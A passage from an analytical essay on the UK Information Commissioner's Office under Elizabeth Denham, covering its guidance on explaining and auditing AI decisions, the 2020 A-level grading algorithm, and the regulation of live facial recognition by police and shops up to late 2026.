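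Process explanations take much less work to supply than explanations of individual decisions. A lender can send every applicant the same page about its testing, but an applicant it refused would still not know why. The ICO reduced this risk by advising that organisations should usually prioritise explanations of rationale and responsibility, but it left the choice to them.

The ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* sets out six steps. The lender would:

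1. choose the explanations that matter most for loans
2. collect and prepare its data with those explanations in mind
3. build a system from which it can extract the reasons
4. translate the statistics into plain language
5. train the staff who use the results, including in the model's limitations
6. decide how to present the explanation, ideally with the most important parts first and the rest within easy reach

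The guidance was less strict about opaque models than Denham had been before MPs in 2018. The ICO accepted a "black box", a model whose workings people cannot follow directly, provided the organisation used extra tools that accurately represented the model's behaviour. Such tools estimate, for example, how much each missed payment added to a credit applicant's risk score. This rule was more realistic, but the estimate can be wrong, and the applicant cannot tell when it is.

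### Is there a legal right to an explanation?

How much of this was compulsory depended partly on how the GDPR was interpreted, which was disputed. Article 22 allowed automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, made without meaningful human involvement, only where a contract required it, a law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. In most such cases the person could ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". But the GDPR mentioned an explanation of a decision already reached only in Recital 71, which was part of its non-binding introductory text.

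Denham told MPs in 2018 that the GDPR gave a right to an explanation in certain cases. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi of the Oxford Internet Institute had argued in 2017 that it did not. Legislators had considered including the right in the binding articles but left it out. Articles 13 and 14 mostly apply when an organisation collects the data, before it has decided anything, so it can only describe in general how the system works. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so the three researchers thought it also concerned the system and not the individual result.

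The ICO replied in its draft guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), that the recital clarifies what the articles mean. It argued that people cannot contest a decision they do not understand, so the right to an explanation was "implicit in Articles 15 and 22". Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles had similarly argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. The ICO added that the general duties of fairness and transparency call for an explanation even where a human makes the final decision.

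The drafting history supports Wachter and her colleagues' reading, while the purpose of the articles supports the ICO's. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question for the EU in February 2025, after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. British courts may consider that ruling but do not have to follow it. Denham's reading has held up well, though in 2018 it was a prediction about what courts would decide.

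### The auditing framework

In March 2019 McDougall's team asked for help developing a method for auditing AI, and Binns and his colleagues posted ideas on a blog for comment during the year. The ICO consulted on a full draft in February 2020 and published the final guidance in July.

The ICO's draft *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* describes the framework as having two parts. The first was a set of tools and procedures for the ICO's own auditors and investigators, whose work can include interviews, on-site tests and analysis of the AI system itself. The second was the guidance, which set out for organisations how the ICO interpreted the law. The ICO has since published some of its audit checks. Its *Statistical accuracy*, for example, includes a check on whether error rates fall within documented limits.

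The ICO wanted senior managers to answer for the risks of AI rather than leave them to engineers. According to Data Protection Report's *Algorithmic decision-making and the UK ICO's guidance on AI* (2020), an organisation's impact assessment should cover how far humans are involved in decisions, the risk of bias or inaccuracy, and the measures to prevent it. An organisation that could not reduce the risks enough might have to stop the project. The ICO also wrote that a developer who trains its own models on personal data is a controller for that training. If DeepMind had trained its own models on the Royal Free's records, it would have struggled to call itself only a processor.

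**Statistical accuracy.** Data protection law has long required personal data to be accurate, meaning that a recorded address or date of birth should be right. Statistical accuracy is how often a model's predictions turn out to be correct. The ICO warned that a single percentage can mislead. If 90% of emails are spam, a filter that blocks everything is 90% accurate and useless, as the ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* points out. The same problem arises with loans. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 would default, and a model tries to pick them out:

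| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts default, lender refuses | 70 correct refusals | 90 false positives |
| Model predicts repayment, lender agrees | 30 false negatives | 810 correct approvals |

The model is right 880 times out of 1,000, or 88%. A lender that approved everybody would score 90% but catch no defaulters. The 88% figure also doesn't show that 90 of the 160 people refused would have repaid. A false negative costs the lender money, while a false positive denies a reliable borrower a loan, so the ICO told organisations to measure both kinds of error and decide what balance suits the purpose. It also said they should record a prediction as a statistically informed guess, not as a fact about the person.

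The ICO described two common causes of bias. If a lending model's training data contain few women, the model will mostly learn what predicts repayment among men. If past lenders discriminated, the model may learn to do the same. Deleting the column for sex or race does not solve this, because other details, such as a postcode or an occupation, can stand in for it. The ICO suggested rebalancing the data, changing how the model learns or adjusting the model after training, and then testing the results for different groups. The Equality Act, which the ICO does not enforce, also requires organisations to avoid unlawful discrimination.

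**Data minimisation** is the GDPR's version of the rule against excessive data, which the Royal Free broke by sharing 1.6 million records for a test. The ICO suggested dropping details that add little to the predictions, using synthetic data, adding random noise, or training a model across several sites without pooling their records.

**Attacks on models.** Deleting or locking away training data may not protect the people in it, because an attacker can sometimes recover personal data from the model. In a model inversion attack, someone who already knows a little about a person uses the model's outputs to infer more. Researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial recognition system this way. In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a particular person was in the training data. If everyone in the data was a patient at an HIV clinic, this would reveal that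 the person was a patient there. The ICO advised developers to watch for suspicious patterns of queries and to avoid fitting models too closely to their training examples, which makes them leak more personal data. It acknowledged that detailed explanations can make attacks easier, so the advice in the two documents partly conflicts.

**Human review.** The ICO said that a decision is not a human one if a person routinely approves the model's output. The reviewer needs the competence and authority to overrule the model, and should weigh factors the model leaves out. The ICO suggested checking how often reviewers disagree with the system, and giving them deliberately misleading results to see whether they notice. The advice was a practical response to Louise Amoore's warning to MPs that people find it hard to decide against an algorithm.

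### The A-level algorithm

Two weeks after the July guidance came out, students across England received school-leaving grades set by an algorithm. The pandemic had cancelled exams, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual then used a model to work out a spread of grades, mainly from the school's past results, and assigned them in rank order. Nearly 40% of the grades released on 13 August 2020 were lower than the teachers had predicted. After four days of protest, ministers abandoned the model and used the teachers' predicted grades instead.

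The guidance came too late to shape the model, but the ICO could have used it to assess the results. Ofqual had given a lengthy process explanation in a technical report of more than 300 pages. The outcome explanation was the problem, because for many students the true reason for their grade was that earlier students at their school had done less well, which they could neither change nor dispute.

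The ICO issued a cautious statement on 14 August. It said the law strictly limits solely automated decisions, repeated Ofqual's position that there had been none because teachers and exam board staff took part, and told worried students to go to the exam boards first. Ofqual's position was weak by the ICO's own standard, because although teachers had supplied the ranking before the model ran, nobody seems to have reviewed each student's final grade with the authority to change it. Norway's data protection authority was bolder about a similar formula for the International Baccalaureate, and gave notice that month that it intended to order corrected grades. After the ministers' reversal, the ICO had little left to order, but it could still have said publicly whether the model had been lawful.

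### Did organisations use the guidance?

The ICO asked 56 organisations about the explanation guidance in its first year. According to Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*, they found it useful but long, and better suited to large organisations than to small firms that buy in their AI. The ICO responded with a short summary and promised case studies. Hackston wrote that the guidance was having "a material impact" on those consulted, but she gave no examples of what they had changed, and a survey of willing organisations is weak evidence about the rest. In March 2023 the ICO revised the July guidance after companies asked for clearer requirements on fairness (ICO, *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, 2023).

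Stronger evidence came after Denham had left. In November 2024 the ICO published the results of its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools, in which it had made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed a person's gender or ethnicity from their name. In March 2026 the ICO reported on more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) noted that many were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement and not telling candidates properly, and that several did not realise or accept that they were doing so. The ICO's auditors clearly used the framework, but six years on many employers had not taken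 in one of its most basic points.

### The end of Article 22

In 2021 the government raised the possibility of dropping Article 22. Denham's office objected, and in its formal response suggested considering extending the article to partly automated decisions instead, because AI increasingly shapes decisions that a person formally makes. The extension would have made it much harder for organisations to avoid the rules by pointing to some human involvement, as Ofqual had done.

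Parliament did not take up the idea. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO described the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). A lender no longer has to show that a contract, a law or the applicant's consent permits a fully automated refusal, but it must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

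The new law puts more of the burden on the person refused, who has to know about the safeguards and use them. But it adopts one of the ICO's main ideas, since a decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", as the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains. The duty to give people information about decisions already taken probably also gives explanations a stronger legal basis than a recital did.

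Both 2020 documents remain in use, although the ICO has marked parts of the explanation guidance as under review because of the 2025 Act. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO listed both among the guidance it was building on for AI agents. Regulations that took effect in May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which Arnold & Porter expect in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, which they never had to do with Denham's guidance. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming on 13 November 2026.

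## How far did Denham restrain facial recognition?

Live facial recognition (LFR) uses cameras to scan every passing face in real time, to identify people or sort them into categories. The Metropolitan Police in London first tried it at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016, a month after Denham took office. South Wales Police followed at a football final in Cardiff in June 2017. In May 2018, the month the new data protection law took effect, Denham opened an investigation into both forces.

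Before a deployment, officers compile a watchlist of images of wanted people, mostly photographs taken in police custody. Software measures each face and converts it into a numerical description called a biometric template. It does the same for everyone who walks past the cameras, then scores how closely each passer-by resembles the people on the watchlist. If a score exceeds a threshold the force has chosen, officers in a nearby van get an alert. They compare the two pictures and tell colleagues on the street, who decide whether to stop the person. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

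### The police trials

ICO staff watched four deployments:

| Place and date | Force | People on watchlist | Alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westfield shopping centre, July 2018 | Metropolitan | 306 | 1 | 0 |
| Westminster, December 2018 | Metropolitan | 2,226 | 5 | 2 |
| Romford, January 2019 | Metropolitan | 2,500 | 10 | 2 |
| Cardiff, February 2019 | South Wales | 830 | 12 | 3 |

The 28 alerts led to seven arrests. The other 21 were not necessarily mistakes, because officers can identify someone correctly and still have no reason to arrest them. The ICO's report on the investigation (2019) does not give the number of faces scanned, false alerts or wanted people the cameras missed, so nobody can work out an error rate from these figures.

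Even with full figures, the error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex followed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. The force put its error rate at about one in 1,000 because it divided its mistakes by all the faces scanned. Both figures can be right, because when almost nobody in a crowd is on the watchlist, a system that rarely makes a mistake about any one face can still be wrong in most of its alerts.

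The two forces differed in how they chose when and where to use the technology, and whom to look for. For its Romford deployment, the Metropolitan Police chose one of London's ten worst areas for violent crime and focused the watchlist on people wanted for violence. South Wales Police chose the day of a Six Nations rugby match because Cardiff would be busy, and its watchlist included everyone it wanted, even people suspected of minor offences. It had no intelligence that any of them would be there. The force argued that a longer list gave it a better chance of catching someone and was better value for money.

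The ICO also found problems at both forces. The Metropolitan Police used an unmarked van in Westminster, and in Romford people leaving the station passed the camera before they could see the sign. Police databases held potentially thousands of custody photographs with no clear legal basis, including some of people who were never convicted. The ICO could not establish that staff had guidance on keeping these off watchlists. South Wales Police had deployed live facial recognition more than 50 times without saying what would count as success.

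Facial recognition software can measure some groups' faces less accurately than others, but South Wales Police had recorded that it expected no difference in effect between groups because the software relies on facial measurements. The ICO cited a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in which commercial systems misjudged the sex of up to 35% of darker-skinned women, but at most 1% of lighter-skinned men. The study tested a different task from watchlist matching, and the ICO noted that these were not necessarily the systems the police used, but the results still gave the forces good reason to test their own.

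The ICO nevertheless concluded in October 2019 that there was "no basis" for regulatory action. It relied partly on a High Court judgment from the previous month, which had found South Wales Police's use of facial recognition lawful. The judgment better explains why the ICO didn't act against that force than why it didn't act against the Metropolitan Police, which was not a party to the case. The ICO had written that the Metropolitan Police's arrangements for meeting its equality duty were "not adequate", and that data protection law also required compliance with equality law. By that reasoning, it had grounds to demand at least one change.

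### What the public thought

In January 2019 the ICO commissioned an online survey of 2,202 adults, in which 82% found police use of live facial recognition acceptable. Sixty per cent accepted scanning everyone in a crowd to find one person, and 58% thought it acceptable for the police to stop them because of a false match.

A separate survey in London found less support. While 57% of Londoners accepted police use, 63% of Black respondents and 56% of Asian respondents opposed it, as did most people under 40. The ICO had weighted its own national sample by age and gender but not ethnicity, so its figure is a poor guide to the views of the people with most reason to fear a mistaken stop. The ICO acknowledged that support was "far from universal". It treated public opinion as relevant, but not decisive, in judging whether LFR served a substantial public interest.

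### The 2019 Opinion

Denham published her advice to all police forces on 31 October 2019, the same day as the investigation report, in the ICO's *The use of live facial recognition technology by law enforcement*. The document was a Commissioner's Opinion, a formal statement of how she read the law. An Opinion guides the ICO's enforcement but does not bind courts.

Denham's most important point was that the law protects everyone the cameras scan, not just people on the watchlist. Turning a face into a template to identify someone is "sensitive processing" under the 2018 Act, even if the system finds no match and deletes the template moments later. Police forces could not rely on consent for this, because people walking down a street have no real chance to give it.

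The police therefore had to show that the scanning was "strictly necessary" for law enforcement, a stricter test than being useful or even necessary. Denham expected them to explain in each impact assessment why live facial recognition would work better than other tactics in that place, and why the benefit justified the intrusion. The more general the aim and the watchlist, the less likely a force was to pass. The test also applied to deployments the police called trials, because they were still scanning real people.

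Denham also asked the government to issue a statutory, binding code of practice "at the earliest opportunity". She warned that without one, each force would decide for itself what was proportionate, and the public could not predict when the police would scan them. In January 2020, without waiting for a code, the Metropolitan Police announced that it would start using LFR in routine operations.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

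Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident supported by the campaign group Liberty, brought the first legal challenge to police use of live facial recognition. He objected to one deployment on a shopping street in December 2017 and another outside an arena in March 2018. Denham intervened to advise the High Court on data protection law.

The court agreed with her that live facial recognition (LFR) processes the biometric data of everyone it scans. But it ruled in September 2019 that the common law, legislation and police policies governing LFR were together clear enough, and that both deployments had been proportionate. It also thought that putting everyone with an outstanding arrest warrant on the watchlist could benefit the public without harming Bridges. Denham thought tailored lists were more likely to be lawful and wanted clearer rules. She accepted the judgment but said nobody should treat it as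 "a blanket authorisation".

Bridges won his appeal on 11 August 2020. The Court of Appeal held that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law". It found South Wales Police's impact assessment defective as a result. It also held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find the two deployments disproportionate or rule out police use of LFR.

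The appeal judgment supported Denham's criticisms of the broad watchlists and unclear rules, but it undermined her decision to take no action. Her office had concluded that South Wales Police's impact assessment met the minimum legal requirements, and had left the adequacy of its equality assessment to another regulator. A private citizen and a campaign group obtained the ruling that the force had broken the law. Denham would have struggled to order the force to stop when the High Court had approved its conduct only a month earlier. After the appeal that obstacle was gone, but she issued no enforcement notice against either force.

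### Shops, stations and billboards

Denham's second Opinion, the ICO's *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places*, came out on 18 June 2021 and covered uses outside policing. It drew on six completed investigations and nine impact assessments that organisations had sent in. One assessment concerned a case the ICO had also investigated, so there were 14 examples.

Eleven involved surveillance, in places such as shops, transport hubs and museums. The ICO thought the systems that went live had probably processed the biometric data of "potentially millions" of people. Some systems could pool watchlists, so a person one company suspected would trigger an alert on entering another's premises. In one case the police had supplied more than 50 images. The ICO also reviewed a plan to use facial recognition in advertising, and knew of proposals for billboards that would estimate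 a passer-by's age, sex or ethnicity and choose an advert to match.

Suppose a supermarket wants to use LFR against shoplifters. Under the UK GDPR it needs a lawful basis, and a further legal condition because it is using biometric data to identify people. It then has to satisfy several tests:

- **Necessity:** could guards, ordinary cameras or some other less intrusive method do the job?
- **Proportionality:** does the expected reduction in theft justify scanning every customer, including children?
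- **Fairness:** how often does the system get it wrong, does it do worse for some groups, and what happens to a customer whom staff wrongly throw out?
- **Transparency:** do customers know about the cameras, and can someone on the watchlist find out and object?

Denham called live facial recognition (LFR) "supercharged CCTV". In *Information Commissioner's Opinion addresses privacy concerns* (Denham, 2021), she reported that none of the organisations in the ICO's six completed investigations could fully justify using it, and that none of the systems that went live fully complied with the law. The ICO also found that controllers often accepted a supplier's accuracy figures without knowing where they came from. All the organisations stopped using LFR or dropped their plans to use it, and the ICO gave them advice and closed the cases with no further action.

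This was the most direct restraint Denham achieved on facial recognition, because every organisation she finished investigating stopped using it. Once they had stopped, an order to stop would have added little. But some of the deployments had lasted for months or years, and Denham did not name the organisations in the Opinion or fine any of them. Other companies could see that the rules were strict but not what penalty they would face for breaking them. Regulators elsewhere had acted more publicly, in cases the ICO itself described. The Swedish authority had fined a local council over facial recognition in schools, the Dutch one had formally warned a supermarket, and three Canadian commissioners had published their findings against a shopping mall owner.

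### Should she have called for a ban?

On the day Denham published her Opinion, two EU bodies adopted a much tougher position. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called for a general ban on using AI to recognise faces and other human features in public places. They argued that the technology would end anonymity in those places. Strict conditions for each user would not prevent that loss if enough users met them.

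Denham wrote that it was "not my role to endorse or ban a technology". This described her powers accurately, since she could order a particular controller to stop using LFR but only Parliament could outlaw it. The EU bodies could not outlaw it either. They were advising legislators on the draft AI Act, and Denham could advise Parliament in the same way. She had already used an Opinion to ask the government for a binding code, so she could have used one to recommend a ban.

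Her better argument was that uses of facial recognition differ. She gave the example of an emergency search for a missing child, which a general ban would rule out. Judging each case on its facts avoids that problem, but it requires a regulator with the staff to investigate many cases and the will to penalise the bad ones. The ICO had completed six investigations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 falls between the two approaches. It bans police from using live facial identification in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people and suspects in serious crimes.

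### Clearview AI

Denham took her toughest action on facial recognition on 29 November 2021, the day before she left office, when the ICO announced that it provisionally intended to fine the American company Clearview AI just over £17 million. Clearview had copied billions of photographs from websites and social media to build a database of faces. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a picture of someone and gets back matching images with links to where they appeared. The system searches stored photographs rather than scanning a crowd, so it is not LFR, but it can act as something like a permanent watchlist of almost anybody with a picture online.

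Denham's successor, John Edwards, reduced the fine to about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered Clearview to delete the data of people in the UK. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, ruled that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction because Clearview's clients were foreign law enforcement and national security bodies. The Upper Tribunal largely reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025, and Clearview appealed.

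The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The UK GDPR covers a company based abroad if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The judges have to decide whether Clearview does such monitoring itself, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states puts it outside the law's scope. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone and says a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The charity Privacy International, which intervened in support of the ICO, argues that only states can claim an exemption for what states do.

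Privacy International's argument seems stronger, because otherwise a private company could escape the law by choosing its customers. By early December 2026, five years after Denham's announcement, the court does not appear to have ruled on whether the ICO had the power to act. Even if the ICO wins, the First-tier Tribunal still has to consider Clearview's challenge to the fine.

### Police and shops since 2021

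After the *Bridges* judgment, the Home Office added a short passage on live facial recognition to its existing surveillance camera code. The College of Policing, the professional body for police, issued national guidance in March 2022. Neither was the specific, binding code that Denham had requested.

Police use of LFR grew anyway. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, a reply to a government consultation, described more forces adopting LFR in 2025, the Metropolitan Police doubling its deployments, and children appearing on watchlists. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The department also reported that crime there fell 10.5% from the year before, but gave no figure for similar areas without cameras,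 so the fall may have had other causes. The Home Office is spending £11 million to triple the number of LFR vans.

Shops also returned to the technology. In March 2023 the ICO closed an investigation into Facewatch, a company that supplies retailers with live facial recognition (LFR) and a shared watchlist. The ICO required changes, including a focus on repeat and serious offenders, but accepted that Facewatch had a legitimate purpose in preventing crime. A commercial system could therefore meet Denham's "high bar". Sainsbury's, one of Britain's largest supermarkets, began a trial with Facewatch in September 2025. In the ICO's 2019 survey, only 38% of people found it acceptable for retailers to use LFR.

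The government consulted on a new law from December 2025 to February 2026, mainly about police use of facial recognition. In *Two cameras, two rules* (2026), the legal commentator William Page argued that the law should cover private users too, because shops and police both scan people in public places. Big Brother Watch likewise complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology had spread through the public and private sectors without specific legislation.

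Ministers accepted much of this on 4 November 2026. They promised a law on police use, separate statutory codes for police and businesses, independent tests for bias, and an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the law will also cover other public bodies.

The plan adopts Denham's main request, seven years after she made it, but may not adopt her standard. The Home Office says police use of LFR must be "intelligence led", and that forces may use it only where officers believe wanted people "could be present". The High Court approved South Wales Police's deployments in 2019 partly because wanted people may have been nearby, but Denham criticised the force's deployment at a rugby match for having no stronger justification. A wanted person could nearly always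 be present in a busy city centre. Whether the plan meets Denham's standard will depend largely on how the code defines necessity and proportionality.

William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan but listed that definition among the matters still open. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked how anyone would enforce the code for businesses and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He had recently seen differences in practice between police forces, the same problem Denham had reported in 2019. On 17 November 2026 he was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill in Parliament, which is to contain the new rules.
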